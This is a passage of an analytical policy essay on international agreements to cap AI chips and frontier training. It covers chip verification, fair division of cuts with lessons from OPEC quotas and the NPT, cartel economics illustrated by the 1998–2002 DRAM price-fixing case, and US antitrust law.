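| Producers obey their governments | Relied on | Relied on, if governments regulate in good faith | Relied on, through national law | Governments "simply tell" them |
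| Leading states see the same danger | Needed among US allies only | A shared understanding is the first step | Both must be "very ASI-concerned" | China's concerns are "similar to ours" |
| Joining beats staying out | Yes, for access to chips | Yes, if the shared benefits are generous | Expected, with sanctions as a fallback | Yes for China, which is behind |
| Cheating is visible | Random audits are probably enough | Unknown at acceptable cost | Practical, since frontier AI takes thousands of chips | 98.5% of existing chips can be traced |

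**Concentration.** Belfield gives the most evidence that chip production is concentrated. He notes that each item nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. O'Keefe says the allies account for over 90% of the supply chain's total value, but warns that his plan would be "seriously weakened unless China was admitted" if China's efforts at independence succeeded. How much a capable Chinese supplier matters depends on the type of agreement. If allies restrict others, excluded buyers could turn to that supplier. In the other two plans China is a party, so Huawei and SMIC would answer to a government that had signed, though their chips would still have to be counted.

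Alexander thinks control of new chips is easy because the companies are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". This assumes that the companies and the client states will obey. Nvidia has obeyed American export rules, though it designed weaker chips that it could still sell under them. It is less clear whether allied governments will accept being treated as client states. O'Keefe expects that, as the controls become more important, these governments may want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of stronger members.

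He also raises the harder problem that a government may not want its firms to obey. His plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and states regulate them "rigorously and in good faith". A state that wants advanced AI for its own security might regulate a favoured company leniently, or develop the AI itself. A producer that followed its government's wishes would then help break the agreement.

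**A shared view of the danger.** Belfield's proposal doesn't depend on Washington and Beijing agreeing about the danger. He thinks the allied states in it have several reasons to take part, including worry about China, reluctance to lose business to badly regulated "compute havens", and concern about frontier AI itself. The proposal by Scher and colleagues requires the two main rivals to strongly fear superintelligence, and they concede that the political will does not yet exist. In Plan A, a series of alarming AI advances creates that will. Plan A puts the chance that something like its plan happens at 5 to 20%.

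Alexander argues that China would accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. By the same reasoning, the United States would give something up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their own draft, and Gan notes that proposals to pace AI face the objection that a government restraining its own industry may lose its lead to a foreign programme. The AI Futures Project avoids this problem by writing its scenario so that America makes only good decisions, while China has to act as a self-interested rival would.

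How much a leader must fear a race before it prefers a tie depends on the payoffs assumed. Suppose coming first is worth 100 to a state, a tie 50 and second place 0, and the leader has a 70% chance of coming first. If the only risk in racing is losing, the race is worth 70 to the leader and 30 to the follower, so only the follower wants the tie. Suppose instead that racing may also end in a catastrophe worth −100 to both, and that a tie avoids it. The leader then prefers the tie only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 12%. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. With these payoffs, a leading government that believed those experts would narrowly choose to race, but it would choose the tie if it counted the catastrophe as worse than −130.

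Plans that restrict others require the parties to know where chips go. Belfield proposes registering each advanced chip and recording every transfer, so that the last recorded holder would be responsible for a missing chip. This directly addresses Axelrod and Keohane's requirement that the parties can identify the cheater. An auditor could check only a sample, because a frontier training run would take too many diverted chips for all of them to escape notice.

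Self-restraint also requires the parties to see what chips are being used for, and to find quite small numbers of them. Scher and colleagues argue that checking is practical because frontier development needs thousands of specialised chips, but breaking their limit in 100 days takes only about 290. They deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and a violation of that size would be far behind today's frontier. Inspectors must therefore look for projects that would fit in an ordinary building.

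Plan A accepts that each side might hide 1.5% of its chips, but this would let the American side hide far more chips than China. If ownership shares had not changed since late 2025, the five American hyperscalers would have about 37 million of the 52 million H100-equivalents extrapolated for the end of 2026, and Chinese companies about 2.6 million. By hiding 1.5%, the American firms would keep about 550,000, enough for almost four training runs of Grok 4's size at once. The Chinese firms would keep 39,000, which would need about a year for one such run. Concealment at the same rate would therefore be a greater threat to China, unless smuggled chips, which these figures leave out, made up the difference. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a hidden project of this kind would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

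Detecting a violation is useful only if the parties know what they will do next. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half a deal because it details how governments would make all use of compute visible but lacks procedures for making decisions together. If inspectors found an unusual training run, the United States and China could both have the full record of it and still disagree about whether it broke the ceiling.

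## Dividing the burden among the parties

Scher and colleagues propose the same training cap for every country. xAI could call the cap unfair because it would have to give up runs of Grok 4's size, while a country that has never trained a large model would give up nothing it does today. That country could also call it unfair, because xAI could keep using Grok 4 while the country could not lawfully train an equal model for as long as the agreement lasted.

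### What an equitable limit could mean

The best argument for equal limits is that the danger of a training run depends on its size, not the developer's nationality. An equal limit is also simple to state, and nobody has to negotiate over exceptions, but the party furthest above the limit loses the most.

Under equal proportional cuts, every party gives up the same fraction of what it has. This preserves the ranking, so no party has to fear that a rival will overtake it merely because both signed. A party that is behind but catching up is worse off, because the agreement keeps it in its current position.

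Limits based on population rest on the idea that each person has an equal claim to the benefits of AI. Developing countries have long argued for something similar in negotiations on greenhouse gases. Countries with many chips and few people would lose out. They could reply that their data centres also serve customers abroad, so a chip's location is a poor guide to whose needs it meets. Limits based on need could account for that, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as a need.

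The parties could also accept unequal limits and pay those who give up more. Chips are worth more to some holders than to others, so a suitable payment can leave everyone better off than a uniform rule would. However, some parties may refuse to give up their lead at any price.

### Three holders who must halve their chips

Suppose three holders have 6 million, 3 million and 1 million AI chips and agree to cut the total from 10 million to 5 million. For the population rule, suppose their populations are in the ratio 1:4:5.

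| Rule | Largest holder | Second | Smallest | Largest compared with second | Likeliest veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 to 1 | |
| Proportional cut | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 | Smallest |
| Equal ceiling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 1 | Largest |
| Equal absolute cut | 4.33 | 1.33 | −0.67 | Impossible | |
| By population | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 to 4 | Largest |

(Chips in millions.)

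The largest holder would prefer the proportional cut, which would leave it with 60% of all chips and increase its lead in time. A training run that takes it 50 days on 6 million chips takes the second holder 100 days on 3 million. Halving both stocks would double those times to 100 and 200 days, so the leader would finish 100 days ahead instead of 50. The smallest holder has the most reason to refuse, because it would give up half of a stock that was already too small to compete. If it stayed out, it would keep its million chips, enough for six runs of Grok 4's size at once.

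An equal ceiling of 2 million chips would take 4 million from the largest holder, 1 million from the second and none from the smallest. The largest holder would probably veto it, especially since the other two would then have 3 million chips between them to its 2 million. The population rule would cut the largest holder's stock by 92% while the smallest holder bought another 1.5 million chips.

Compensation might make the equal ceiling acceptable to the largest holder. Under that ceiling, it would give up a million more chips than under the proportional cut, and each of the others would keep half a million more. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a million chips are worth $31 billion, so the others could offer about $16 billion each. A company might accept that, but a government that thinks its lead in AI will decide its security probably wouldn't.

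Real holdings are more unequal than this. On the extrapolation for the end of 2026, the five American hyperscalers would have about 14 times as many chips as Chinese companies. That ratio would stay the same if everyone halved their stock. If the total were halved by an equal ceiling instead, with the hyperscalers counted as one holder, they would have to cut their stock by 70%, from 37 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, while the Chinese companies would cut nothing.

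A training cap avoids the need to divide the stock of chips, because owners keep theirs for other work. But the American firms would still have 14 times as much capacity for serving customers, and for resuming unrestricted training if the agreement collapsed.

### How OPEC's members measured themselves

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has divided production among unequal members since March 1982, when it set a ceiling of 18 million barrels a day and gave each member a quota. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003) reports that members kept exceeding their quotas and that the price of oil fell below $10 a barrel in the summer of 1986.

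That year the members looked for a formula they would all consider fair. They considered reserves, production capacity, past share of production, domestic consumption, production costs, dependence on oil exports, population and foreign debt. Someone objected to each. Capacity favours countries rich enough to maintain spare wells. Rewarding past production encourages members to pump more whenever demand is high. A quota based on population could be larger than a country can fill, and an allowance for debt would reward bad financial management. The search for a "scientific" formula failed over how to weight the factors, according to MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988).

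Many OPEC members treated their reserves as a state secret, so nobody else could check the figures. The reported figures rose abruptly in the 1980s. The peak-oil theorist Colin Campbell compares those from before and after the rise in Resilience's *ASPO* (2005).

| Country | Before (billion barrels) | After (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | 31 | 92 |
| Iran | 49 | 93 |
| Iraq | 47 | 100 |
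| Kuwait | 64 | 90 |
| Saudi Arabia | 170 | 258 |

Transport Geography's *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* notes that the five together raised their reserves by about 75% while oil prices were falling and without significant new fields. Ali Hussain, who worked in OPEC's economics department until 1986, gives somewhat different dates and a smaller total increase of 237 billion barrels in Oil & Gas Journal's *Comment* (2005). He also found that Kuwait reported reserves of exactly 96.5 billion barrels every year from 1991 to 2002, although it pumped almost 7.8 billion barrels in that time.

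Analysts disagree about the cause. Campbell thinks Kuwait moved first, to get a larger quota, and the others followed. Abu Dhabi's new figure matched the 92 billion barrels Kuwait had reached by 1987, and Iran's was one billion higher. But he allows that the earlier estimates may have been too cautious, and he suspects that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia began counting oil they had already extracted.

Outside assessments of the official reserve figures are mixed. The International Energy Agency put the reserves of almost all OPEC producers well below those figures, according to MEES's *IEA Estimates Of OPEC Members Liquids Reserves Significantly Lower Than OPECs Own* (2002). But CNN's *Saudi Arabia has always claimed vast oil reserves* (2019) reports that the American consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton arrived at 268.5 billion barrels for Saudi Arabia, slightly more than the government's own 266.3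 billion. The consultancy examined 54 major reservoirs, according to Hart Energy. Its audit is good evidence that the Saudi figure was roughly right by then, but it does little to explain why the figure jumped some thirty years earlier and is no evidence about the other four countries.

The link between reserves and quotas was also looser than people often claim. Campbell and Hussain both write that reserves partly determined quotas, but the members never agreed on a formula. *OPEC's challenge* says that members raised their reserve figures because they expected one. If that is right, governments that expect an AI agreement may adjust their chip counts before anyone drafts it.

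Whether holders would overstate or understate their chips depends on the rule. Suppose three holders divide a total allowance of 5 million chips in proportion to what each declares, and the smallest declares 2 million instead of 1 million. Its allowance rises from 0.5 million to 0.91 million, and the others' allowances shrink. If the others double their declarations too, all the allowances return to their original sizes. If each holder must instead halve whatever it declares, and all of them declare double, nobody has to remove any chips. An equal ceiling rewards understating. Under a ceiling of 2 million, the largest holder could declare 5 million of its 6 million chips and keep the hidden million as well as the 2 million it is allowed.

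Inspectors can expose an exaggerated chip count more easily than an exaggerated estimate of oil reserves, because they can ask to see the chips. A government could still rush to buy chips before the count. Negotiators could prevent that by setting the baseline at a past date, but this would penalise countries that have only just begun to build.

The United Arab Emirates left OPEC in 2026 over a similar grievance. It had expanded its capacity to about 4.85 million barrels a day, but its quotas still started from a baseline of about 3.5 million, according to Varghese in *How much control does OPEC still have over oil prices*. Belfield names the UAE and Saudi Arabia among the large importers of AI chips that could resent limits on their access.

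Independent measurement is of limited help in dividing the burden. OPEC+, which adds Russia and other producers to OPEC, had the consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton spend two years assessing what each member can produce. On 29 November 2026, its members put off a decision on new baselines until June 2027, according to Gulf News' *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision*. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* describes the same statement as approving the assessment and postponing only the quotas. Iraq has reportedly rejected its result of below 5 million barrels a day and claims 5.2 million. Its oil minister also appealed to Iraq's rights as a founding member, a claim that measuring capacity cannot settle.

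### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, gave its members openly unequal duties. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI committed every party to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

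All five still have nuclear weapons. Many non-possessors complain that they have kept their side of the bargain and the possessors have not. The possessors can answer that the American and Russian arsenals have shrunk by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s. But Article VI contains no deadline or numbers, and nobody inspects compliance with it, whereas inspectors regularly visit the non-possessors' nuclear plants. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and none of the possessors has joined it. India never signed the NPT, and in 1998, shortly after the country's second round of nuclear tests, the politician Jaswant Singh defended its position in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*.

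Belfield concedes that his Secure Chips Agreement could attract the same criticism, that it unfairly allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. Scher and colleagues would hold all parties to the same training cap but would not give them equal control over it. Their draft allows the thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and it keeps the American-Chinese council in charge small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent. Other countries would therefore be bound by a cap that the United States and China may be able to raise.

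The NPT's history suggests that the leaders' duties should also have dates and numbers. Under the equal ceiling, for instance, the largest holder could cut its stock from 6 million chips to 3 million in the first year and to 2 million in the second. The second-largest holder would make its own cut only after inspectors had confirmed the first of these cuts.

### What producers would lose

Chip producers could lose far more than half their sales if chip owners halved their stock. If the same stock of 10 million chips had kept growing 2.6-fold a year, producers would have sold another 16 million within a year. If owners instead cut the stock to 5 million and held it there, and chips lasted five years, producers would sell about 1 million replacements a year. They would sell even fewer while owners could use their surplus chips as spares.

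Developers and cloud companies, on the other hand, would spend less. Suppose an agreement halved Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $89 billion a quarter. Its customers would keep about $45 billion, and Nvidia, at a gross margin of 70%, would lose about $31 billion in gross profit. The customers could compensate Nvidia in full and have over $13 billion left. But much of that would have gone to TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers, who would also want compensation. The customers would also lose the money they expected to earn with the chips. A developer that was buying chips only to keep up with a rival would lose the least.

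This burden would fall heavily on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, although most frontier development takes place in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they suggest incentives only for states.

Continued sales for permitted uses would help producers more. For example, under a training cap, OpenAI would still need chips for the half of its compute that serves users. Belfield also suggests that states barred from buying ordinary chips could buy ones with restricted connections. This would give producers access to a market that export controls now close to them, provided the restrictions prevent large training runs.

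Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes a case in which four subscribers allege that an agreed slowdown makes their paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety, but object to the companies arranging the slowdown among themselves.

### Offers to outsiders, and their critics

In the proposals described above, states that give up frontier training would mostly receive access to chips, models or computing capacity in return. Suppliers like online access because they can withdraw it from a state that cheats, but recipients have to worry that suppliers will withdraw it for some other reason.

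Chinese critics can already cite a case in which foreign users lost access to American models. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an opinion piece in the state-owned China Daily, Wang and Zhang (2026) write that the United States government told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not reliably check who its users were, so it took the models offline worldwide. A country that had given up its own training in exchange for access to those models would have had neither.

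China has made developing countries a rival offer. President Xi Jinping proposed a China-led network for open-source AI at the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026). A club that offers only revocable access would have to compete with models that any country can download and keep.

The same weekend, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. In his essay, he also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported the slowdown. A China Daily editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, compared the three companies' plan to "a club whose membership rules have been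 drafted before the guest list is announced".

The objection serves China's interests, but it is hard to dismiss when the same essay proposes a joint slowdown and asks for one party to be denied chips. It also does not come from indifference to the danger. On the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework that warned of AI systems improving themselves, which also concerned Amodei.

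China says it prefers rules made through the United Nations. Its foreign ministry backed UN talks on an international AI institution in 2023, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A UN process would let developing countries help draft the rules, but it would involve a much larger group than Olson thought could easily cooperate.

A place in the negotiations would answer the editorial's complaint, but some influential Chinese advisers object to the slowdown itself. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, who said at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount." Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. An adviser with that view would see little to gain from dividing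 the cuts more fairly.

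## Testing whether producers would keep the agreement

Among the arrangements economists have studied, a cartel is the closest to an agreement by competing chip producers not to sell chips for frontier training. A cartel's members agree to turn down sales that each would like to make. They can't ask a court to enforce their agreement, and competition law might forbid the chip producers' agreement too, so each member will comply only while doing so is in its interest.

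### Why secret cheating pays

A cartel profits by keeping the price above the competitive level, and at that price every member would like to sell more. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), by the economist George Stigler, bases its account of cartels on this problem. A member that can break the agreement secretly earns more than one that keeps it, so the others have to enforce it. For Stigler, this mostly means detecting secret discounts, because once rivals discover a discount, they match it and it stops winning customers.

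Rivals usually have to infer a discount from the customers they lose, but customers also leave for innocent reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) illustrates this with a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20. A fair die would do at least that badly about 8% of the time, so the player can't be sure of being cheated. After 400 losses in 1,000 rounds, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, but by then the player has lost 100 more rounds than expected.

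Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could take before its rivals ought to suspect it. With three equal sellers and 20 buyers, 95% of whom normally stay with their supplier, the cheater can take extra sales from each rival worth 11.3% of a seller's average sales. With 400 buyers it can take only 2.1%, because random changes even out over many customers. Having few buyers also makes leaks less likely. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, the chance that it hears about at least one is 63% when 100 customers get discounts, but only 5% when five do. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a chip producer could cheat on a large scale in very few deals.

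Stigler thought two arrangements would remove most of the temptation to cheat. The members could fix each firm's market share, inspect output, and make firms that exceed their share compensate the others, or they could assign each buyer to a single seller. Both look workable for AI chips because there are few large buyers. But they control only how many chips a producer sells and to whom. A producer could stay within its share, sell only to the cloud company assigned to it, and still supply frontier training if that company rents the chips to a developer.

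Edward Green and Robert Porter studied false suspicion in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). The firms in their model can see the market price but not the strength of demand or one another's output. They agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then resumes cooperating. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely, so firms keep the agreement if the expected loss from a price war is at least as large as the immediate gain. Price wars still break out when demand happens to be weak. The firms take part even though they know nobody has cheated, because cheating would become safe if they ignored low prices.

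Chip producers would also need a signal that one of them had broken the agreement. The obvious signal is an AI model well beyond existing ones, but a developer could train such a model on chips it already had, or with better algorithms. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% in each quarter of cooperation, and the producers responded to every alarm with a year of unrestricted sales, they would be selling freely about a sixth of the time. A cartel can return to its old prices after a price war, but the AI chips sold during a year of unrestricted sales would stay in data centres. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, they would outnumber all the chips installed before that year.

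### How long cheating can go unseen

The temptation to cheat depends on the number of sellers, how long they take to notice, and how much they value future profit. Suppose *n* equal sellers share a joint profit of *P* a month. The discount factor *δ* is the value today of a dollar that arrives in a month. A seller that complies forever gets *P*/*n* every month, which is worth

(*P*/*n*) / (1 − *δ*).

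A cheater undercuts the others slightly and takes the whole market. It earns *P* a month for *k* months, until they notice. Cooperation then ends for good and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero, so cheating is worth

*P* (1 − *δᵏ*) / (1 − *δ*).

Complying is at least as good as cheating if 1/*n* is no smaller than 1 − *δᵏ*, which rearranges to

*δᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The table gives the longest delay, in whole months, that satisfies this condition.

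| Equal sellers | *δ* = 0.99 | *δ* = 0.98 | *δ* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 34 | 13 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 7 |
| 5 | 22 | 11 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

A monthly factor of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 13% a year. At that rate, three sellers can tolerate a delay of about 40 months and ten sellers about 10, because cheating triples a firm's profit when there are three sellers and multiplies it by ten when there are ten. The lower factors can reflect doubt about the agreement as well as impatience. A firm that sees a 4% chance each month that the agreement will collapse anyway should reduce its factor from 0.99 to about 0.95. Three such firms can tolerate a delay of only seven months, so doubts about whether an agreement will last make it less likely to last.

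The economists Rotemberg and Saloner found that the temptation to break a collusive agreement is often greater when demand is high, because the cheater gains from today's large market and gives up profits from a later, smaller one. With three sellers, a monthly discount factor of 0.99 and a delay of 30 months, complying in a steady market is worth about 33 months of joint profit and cheating about 26. If a boom doubles profits for those 30 months only, complying is worth about 42 months of steady-market joint profit and cheating about 52.

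### Where chip producers differ from the model

This calculation assumes that a cheating producer can supply the whole market at once, but AI chip producers are short of capacity. A producer that has already sold everything it can make gains from cheating only if the forbidden buyer pays more than the permitted buyer it would otherwise supply. If frontier developers offered 10% more than other customers, a sold-out producer that cheated would raise its revenue by at most 10%. The shortage also weakens the punishment for cheating, because sold-out rivals can't start a price war.

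But the agreement might end the shortage. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. If producers stopped supplying frontier training and that demand disappeared, they could have chips to spare, and each would have more reason to cheat than when it signed.

The producers also share one main foundry, TSMC, which says it makes nearly all AI chips. TSMC knows how many chips each designer has ordered, so a designer could hardly exceed an output quota without TSMC noticing. This would give the members the inspection of output that Stigler recommended. But TSMC doesn't necessarily know who ends up with the chips, and it earns money on every extra order, so it has little reason to report a designer that cheats. If TSMC wanted to restrict supply itself, it could do so without an agreement among the designers, and the number of designers would no longer matter much.

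The designers are far from equal in market share, which is the biggest departure from the model. For a seller with market share *s*, the condition becomes *δᵏ* ≥ 1 − *s*. With *δ* = 0.99, Nvidia, with 62.5% of the market, could tolerate a delay of 97 months and Google, with 25.4%, a delay of 29 months, but AMD, with about 5%, could tolerate only 5 months. AMD has the least to lose from a price war and the most to gain from other firms' customers, if it could get enough chips from TSMC to serve them. Leaving AMD out of the agreement wouldn't help, because it could then sell to those customers openly.

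Jackson and Hogg also think collusion is relatively unlikely at the leading edge of AI hardware, because technology there changes quickly, one firm often has most of the market, and a leader can earn monopoly profits legally from its own inventions. They consider collusion more likely in mature parts of the supply chain, such as computer memory, where a few firms sell interchangeable products.

### The memory-chip cartel of 1998 to 2002

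From 1998 to 2002, ten producers of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers, coordinated their prices. They were Samsung and Hynix of South Korea, Micron of the United States, Infineon of Germany, Nanya of Taiwan, and the Japanese firms NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi and Elpida, which took over the memory business of NEC and Hitachi. Samsung, Micron and Hynix (now SK Hynix) are today's makers of HBM, which is made of stacked DRAM chips.

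The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) dates the cartel from 1 July 1998 to 15 June 2002. Its members mostly dealt with each other in pairs, sharing secret information and coordinating the prices they quoted to large computer makers. US prosecutors charged a slightly shorter conspiracy, beginning in April 1999, that directly affected Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005), the conspirators agreed on price levels for particular customers in meetings and conversations, then issued quotations to match. They also exchanged information about their sales to those customers to monitor and enforce the agreement. This addressed Stigler's problem: with so few big customers, each firm could compare what its rivals had promised with what they reported selling.

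Elpida and another producer also rigged a sale to the computer maker Sun Microsystems in March 2002. They agreed beforehand how to split the order and submitted bids designed to produce that split, according to the Department of Justice's *Japanese Company Agrees To Plead Guilty To Participating In DRAM Price-Fixing Conspiracy* (2006).

The cartel ended in the month that a US grand jury subpoenaed Micron's documents. A regional sales manager at Micron withheld and altered some of them, and later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. Micron applied to the European Commission for immunity on 29 August 2002, according to *Putting the Settlement Procedure into Practice*, by the Commission official Dekeyser (2010). Five more members asked for leniency between December 2003 and February 2006. Infineon, the first of them, got a 45% reduction in its fine, and Samsung got 18%. The Commission never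 had to inspect any premises in Europe.

| Company | US criminal fine (by November 2006) | EU fine (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $300 million | €145.7 million |
| Hynix | $185 million | €51.5 million |
| Infineon | $160 million | €56.7 million |
| Elpida, NEC and Hitachi | $84 million (Elpida only) | €41.3 million |
| Toshiba | None | €17.6 million |
| Mitsubishi | None | €16.6 million |
| Nanya | None | €1.8 million |
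| Micron | None | None (immunity) |

The European fines totaled about €331 million. American fines, including those on individuals, exceeded $731 million, and prosecutors had charged 17 people by November 2006, according to the Department of Justice's *Elpida Memory Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2006). Employees of Infineon, Hynix, Samsung and Elpida accepted prison terms of four to eight months.

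It is hard to say whether the cartel was still worth it for its members. The Department of Justice's *Hynix Plea Agreement* puts Hynix's affected sales to American computer makers at $839 million. Hynix's American fine would have exceeded the extra revenue from those sales only if the cartel had raised prices by less than about 28%. A firm deciding whether to join would also have considered the chance of never being caught.

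The case shows that rival chip producers from five countries can coordinate for almost four years without government help. In the simple model, ten equal sellers with a monthly discount factor of 0.99 must discover cheating within about ten months for their agreement to hold. Either the members' exchange of sales information revealed cheating faster than that, or they had less to gain from cheating than the model assumes.

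The cartel's members seem to have coordinated prices much better than quantities. Samsung's plea agreement with the Department of Justice records that the company substantially increased its capacity and output during the conspiracy. Prices fell sharply at times, and the members' attempts to slow the fall had "varying levels of effectiveness". Samsung helped negotiate the agreement's wording and had an interest in making the cartel look weak, but a claim that it had expanded its factories would have been easy to check. The first three Samsung employees to plead guilty all worked in sales or marketing, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006). A sales manager can quote an agreed price without changing what the factories produce. A promise not to sell for frontier training could require a firm to produce less, which Samsung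 evidently did not do.

### A promise that lowers profits

The memory makers had a reason to keep their cartel going because they expected it to raise their profits. A limit on sales for frontier training would probably lower producers' profits, so ending the agreement in response to cheating would reward them instead of punishing them.

Suppose three producers each earn 80 a month from permitted sales and 20 from sales for frontier training. If all of them keep their agreement to stop the frontier sales, each earns 80. If one secretly cheats, it takes all the forbidden orders and earns 140. When the others find out, the agreement ends and each goes back to earning 100. A cheater in an ordinary cartel loses profit when cooperation ends, but this one still earns 20 more than it would have by complying. Cheating is therefore profitable however patient the producers are, even if the others catch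 the cheater immediately.

A government could change this with a fine. If the government always discovers cheating after 12 months and the monthly discount factor is 0.99, a single fine would have to equal about 28 months of the firm's ordinary profit of 100 a month. Most of that is needed because a firm that cheats is then permanently free of the agreement. If the government also made the firm comply again, a fine of about eight months' profit would be enough, because it would only have to cancel the gains from the 12 months of cheating.

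Even the smaller fine, eight months of gross profit, would cost Nvidia over $160 billion, more than 200 times all the American fines in the memory case. This estimate uses Nvidia's latest data-centre revenue, $89 billion a quarter, which implies a gross profit of about $21 billion a month. Gross profit overstates what Nvidia keeps, and the fine would shrink or grow with the share of profits the promise covered, assumed here to be a fifth. Each 10% of data-centre revenue that the promise ruled out would cost Nvidia about $9 billion in sales a quarter.

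Nvidia has not shown much interest in giving up such sales. The AI developers that called for a slowdown in September 2026 said they could not arrange one alone. In *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, Hsiao (2026) says one of the sharpest rebuttals came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk is also a sales pitch. His remark is better evidence about Nvidia's interests than about the danger, because he profits when people are not afraid. He does have a point, since a developer that sells security tools can profit from fear of cyberattacks.

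### Whether fear of catastrophe would change the incentives

A producer might restrain itself out of fear. If frontier training could lead to a catastrophe that killed a company's owners, staff and customers, the money from selling chips for it would be worth less than it appears. Suppose each producer's ordinary sales for frontier training create a risk that every producer counts as a loss of 10 a month. When all three sell freely, each earns 100 but counts a loss of 30 from the risk, leaving 70. That is less than the 80 it gets when everyone complies, so ending cooperation would again punish each producer.

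A cheater that fills all three producers' forbidden orders earns 140 and bears the same risk of 30, which leaves 110. It does no better than a complying producer if

80 ≥ 110 (1 − *δᵏ*) + 70 *δᵏ*,

or *δᵏ* ≥ 0.75. With a monthly factor of 0.99, the promise can survive a delay of up to 28 months with no fines at all. Enough shared fear would thus make a training limit work like an ordinary cartel. The producers would be protecting their safety where the memory makers were protecting their prices.

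The usual reply is that each producer's sales add little to the danger. In this example, a producer that refuses the forbidden orders on its own gives up 20 in profit to avoid a risk it counts as a loss of 10. If the refused customer buys from a rival, the producer loses the 20 and avoids no risk. If fear were their only reason to refuse, the three producers would therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma.

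The reply doesn't rule out an agreement, though it is right about a firm acting alone. An agreement makes a difference mainly when each producer would give up between about 7 and 20 in profit to avoid the risk from any one producer's sales, including its own. Below that range, the risk from all three producers' sales together matters less to each of them than the 20 it earns, so all three prefer to sell freely. Above it, each would refuse the orders even without a promise, as long as no rival filled them.

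The reply is also weaker for some producers than for others. Micron has two rivals in HBM, so it could reasonably think its refusal would change little. ASML and TSMC have no comparable rivals, so either could eventually reduce the total risk by refusing, even if no other producer did.

Every producer whose sales matter would have to share the fear. If two of the three count the risk at 10 and the third at zero, selling freely is still worth 100 to the third, so it will cheat no matter how quickly the others would notice. The others can't observe its beliefs, and it has an incentive to claim to be afraid while they hold back. Rivals who had heard Huang call the alarm a sales pitch might not believe a later promise from Nvidia, even a sincere one. A firm in that position could become more credible by giving up revenue first, for example by turning down a large order from a frontier developer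 before anyone else had signed.

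## Getting an agreement past competition law

In the United States, it can be a crime for rival companies to agree to restrict their sales. That includes chip producers that agree to stop supplying frontier AI training because they fear it, and their good motive would help them less than they might expect. In September 2026, the heads of several AI developers publicly backed a slowdown, and customers sued them under the same law within a week.

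### What US law bans outright and what it weighs

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as always unreasonable, or illegal "per se": fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up customers and limiting output. In these cases, courts ask whether the firms made the agreement and ignore their reasons for it. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

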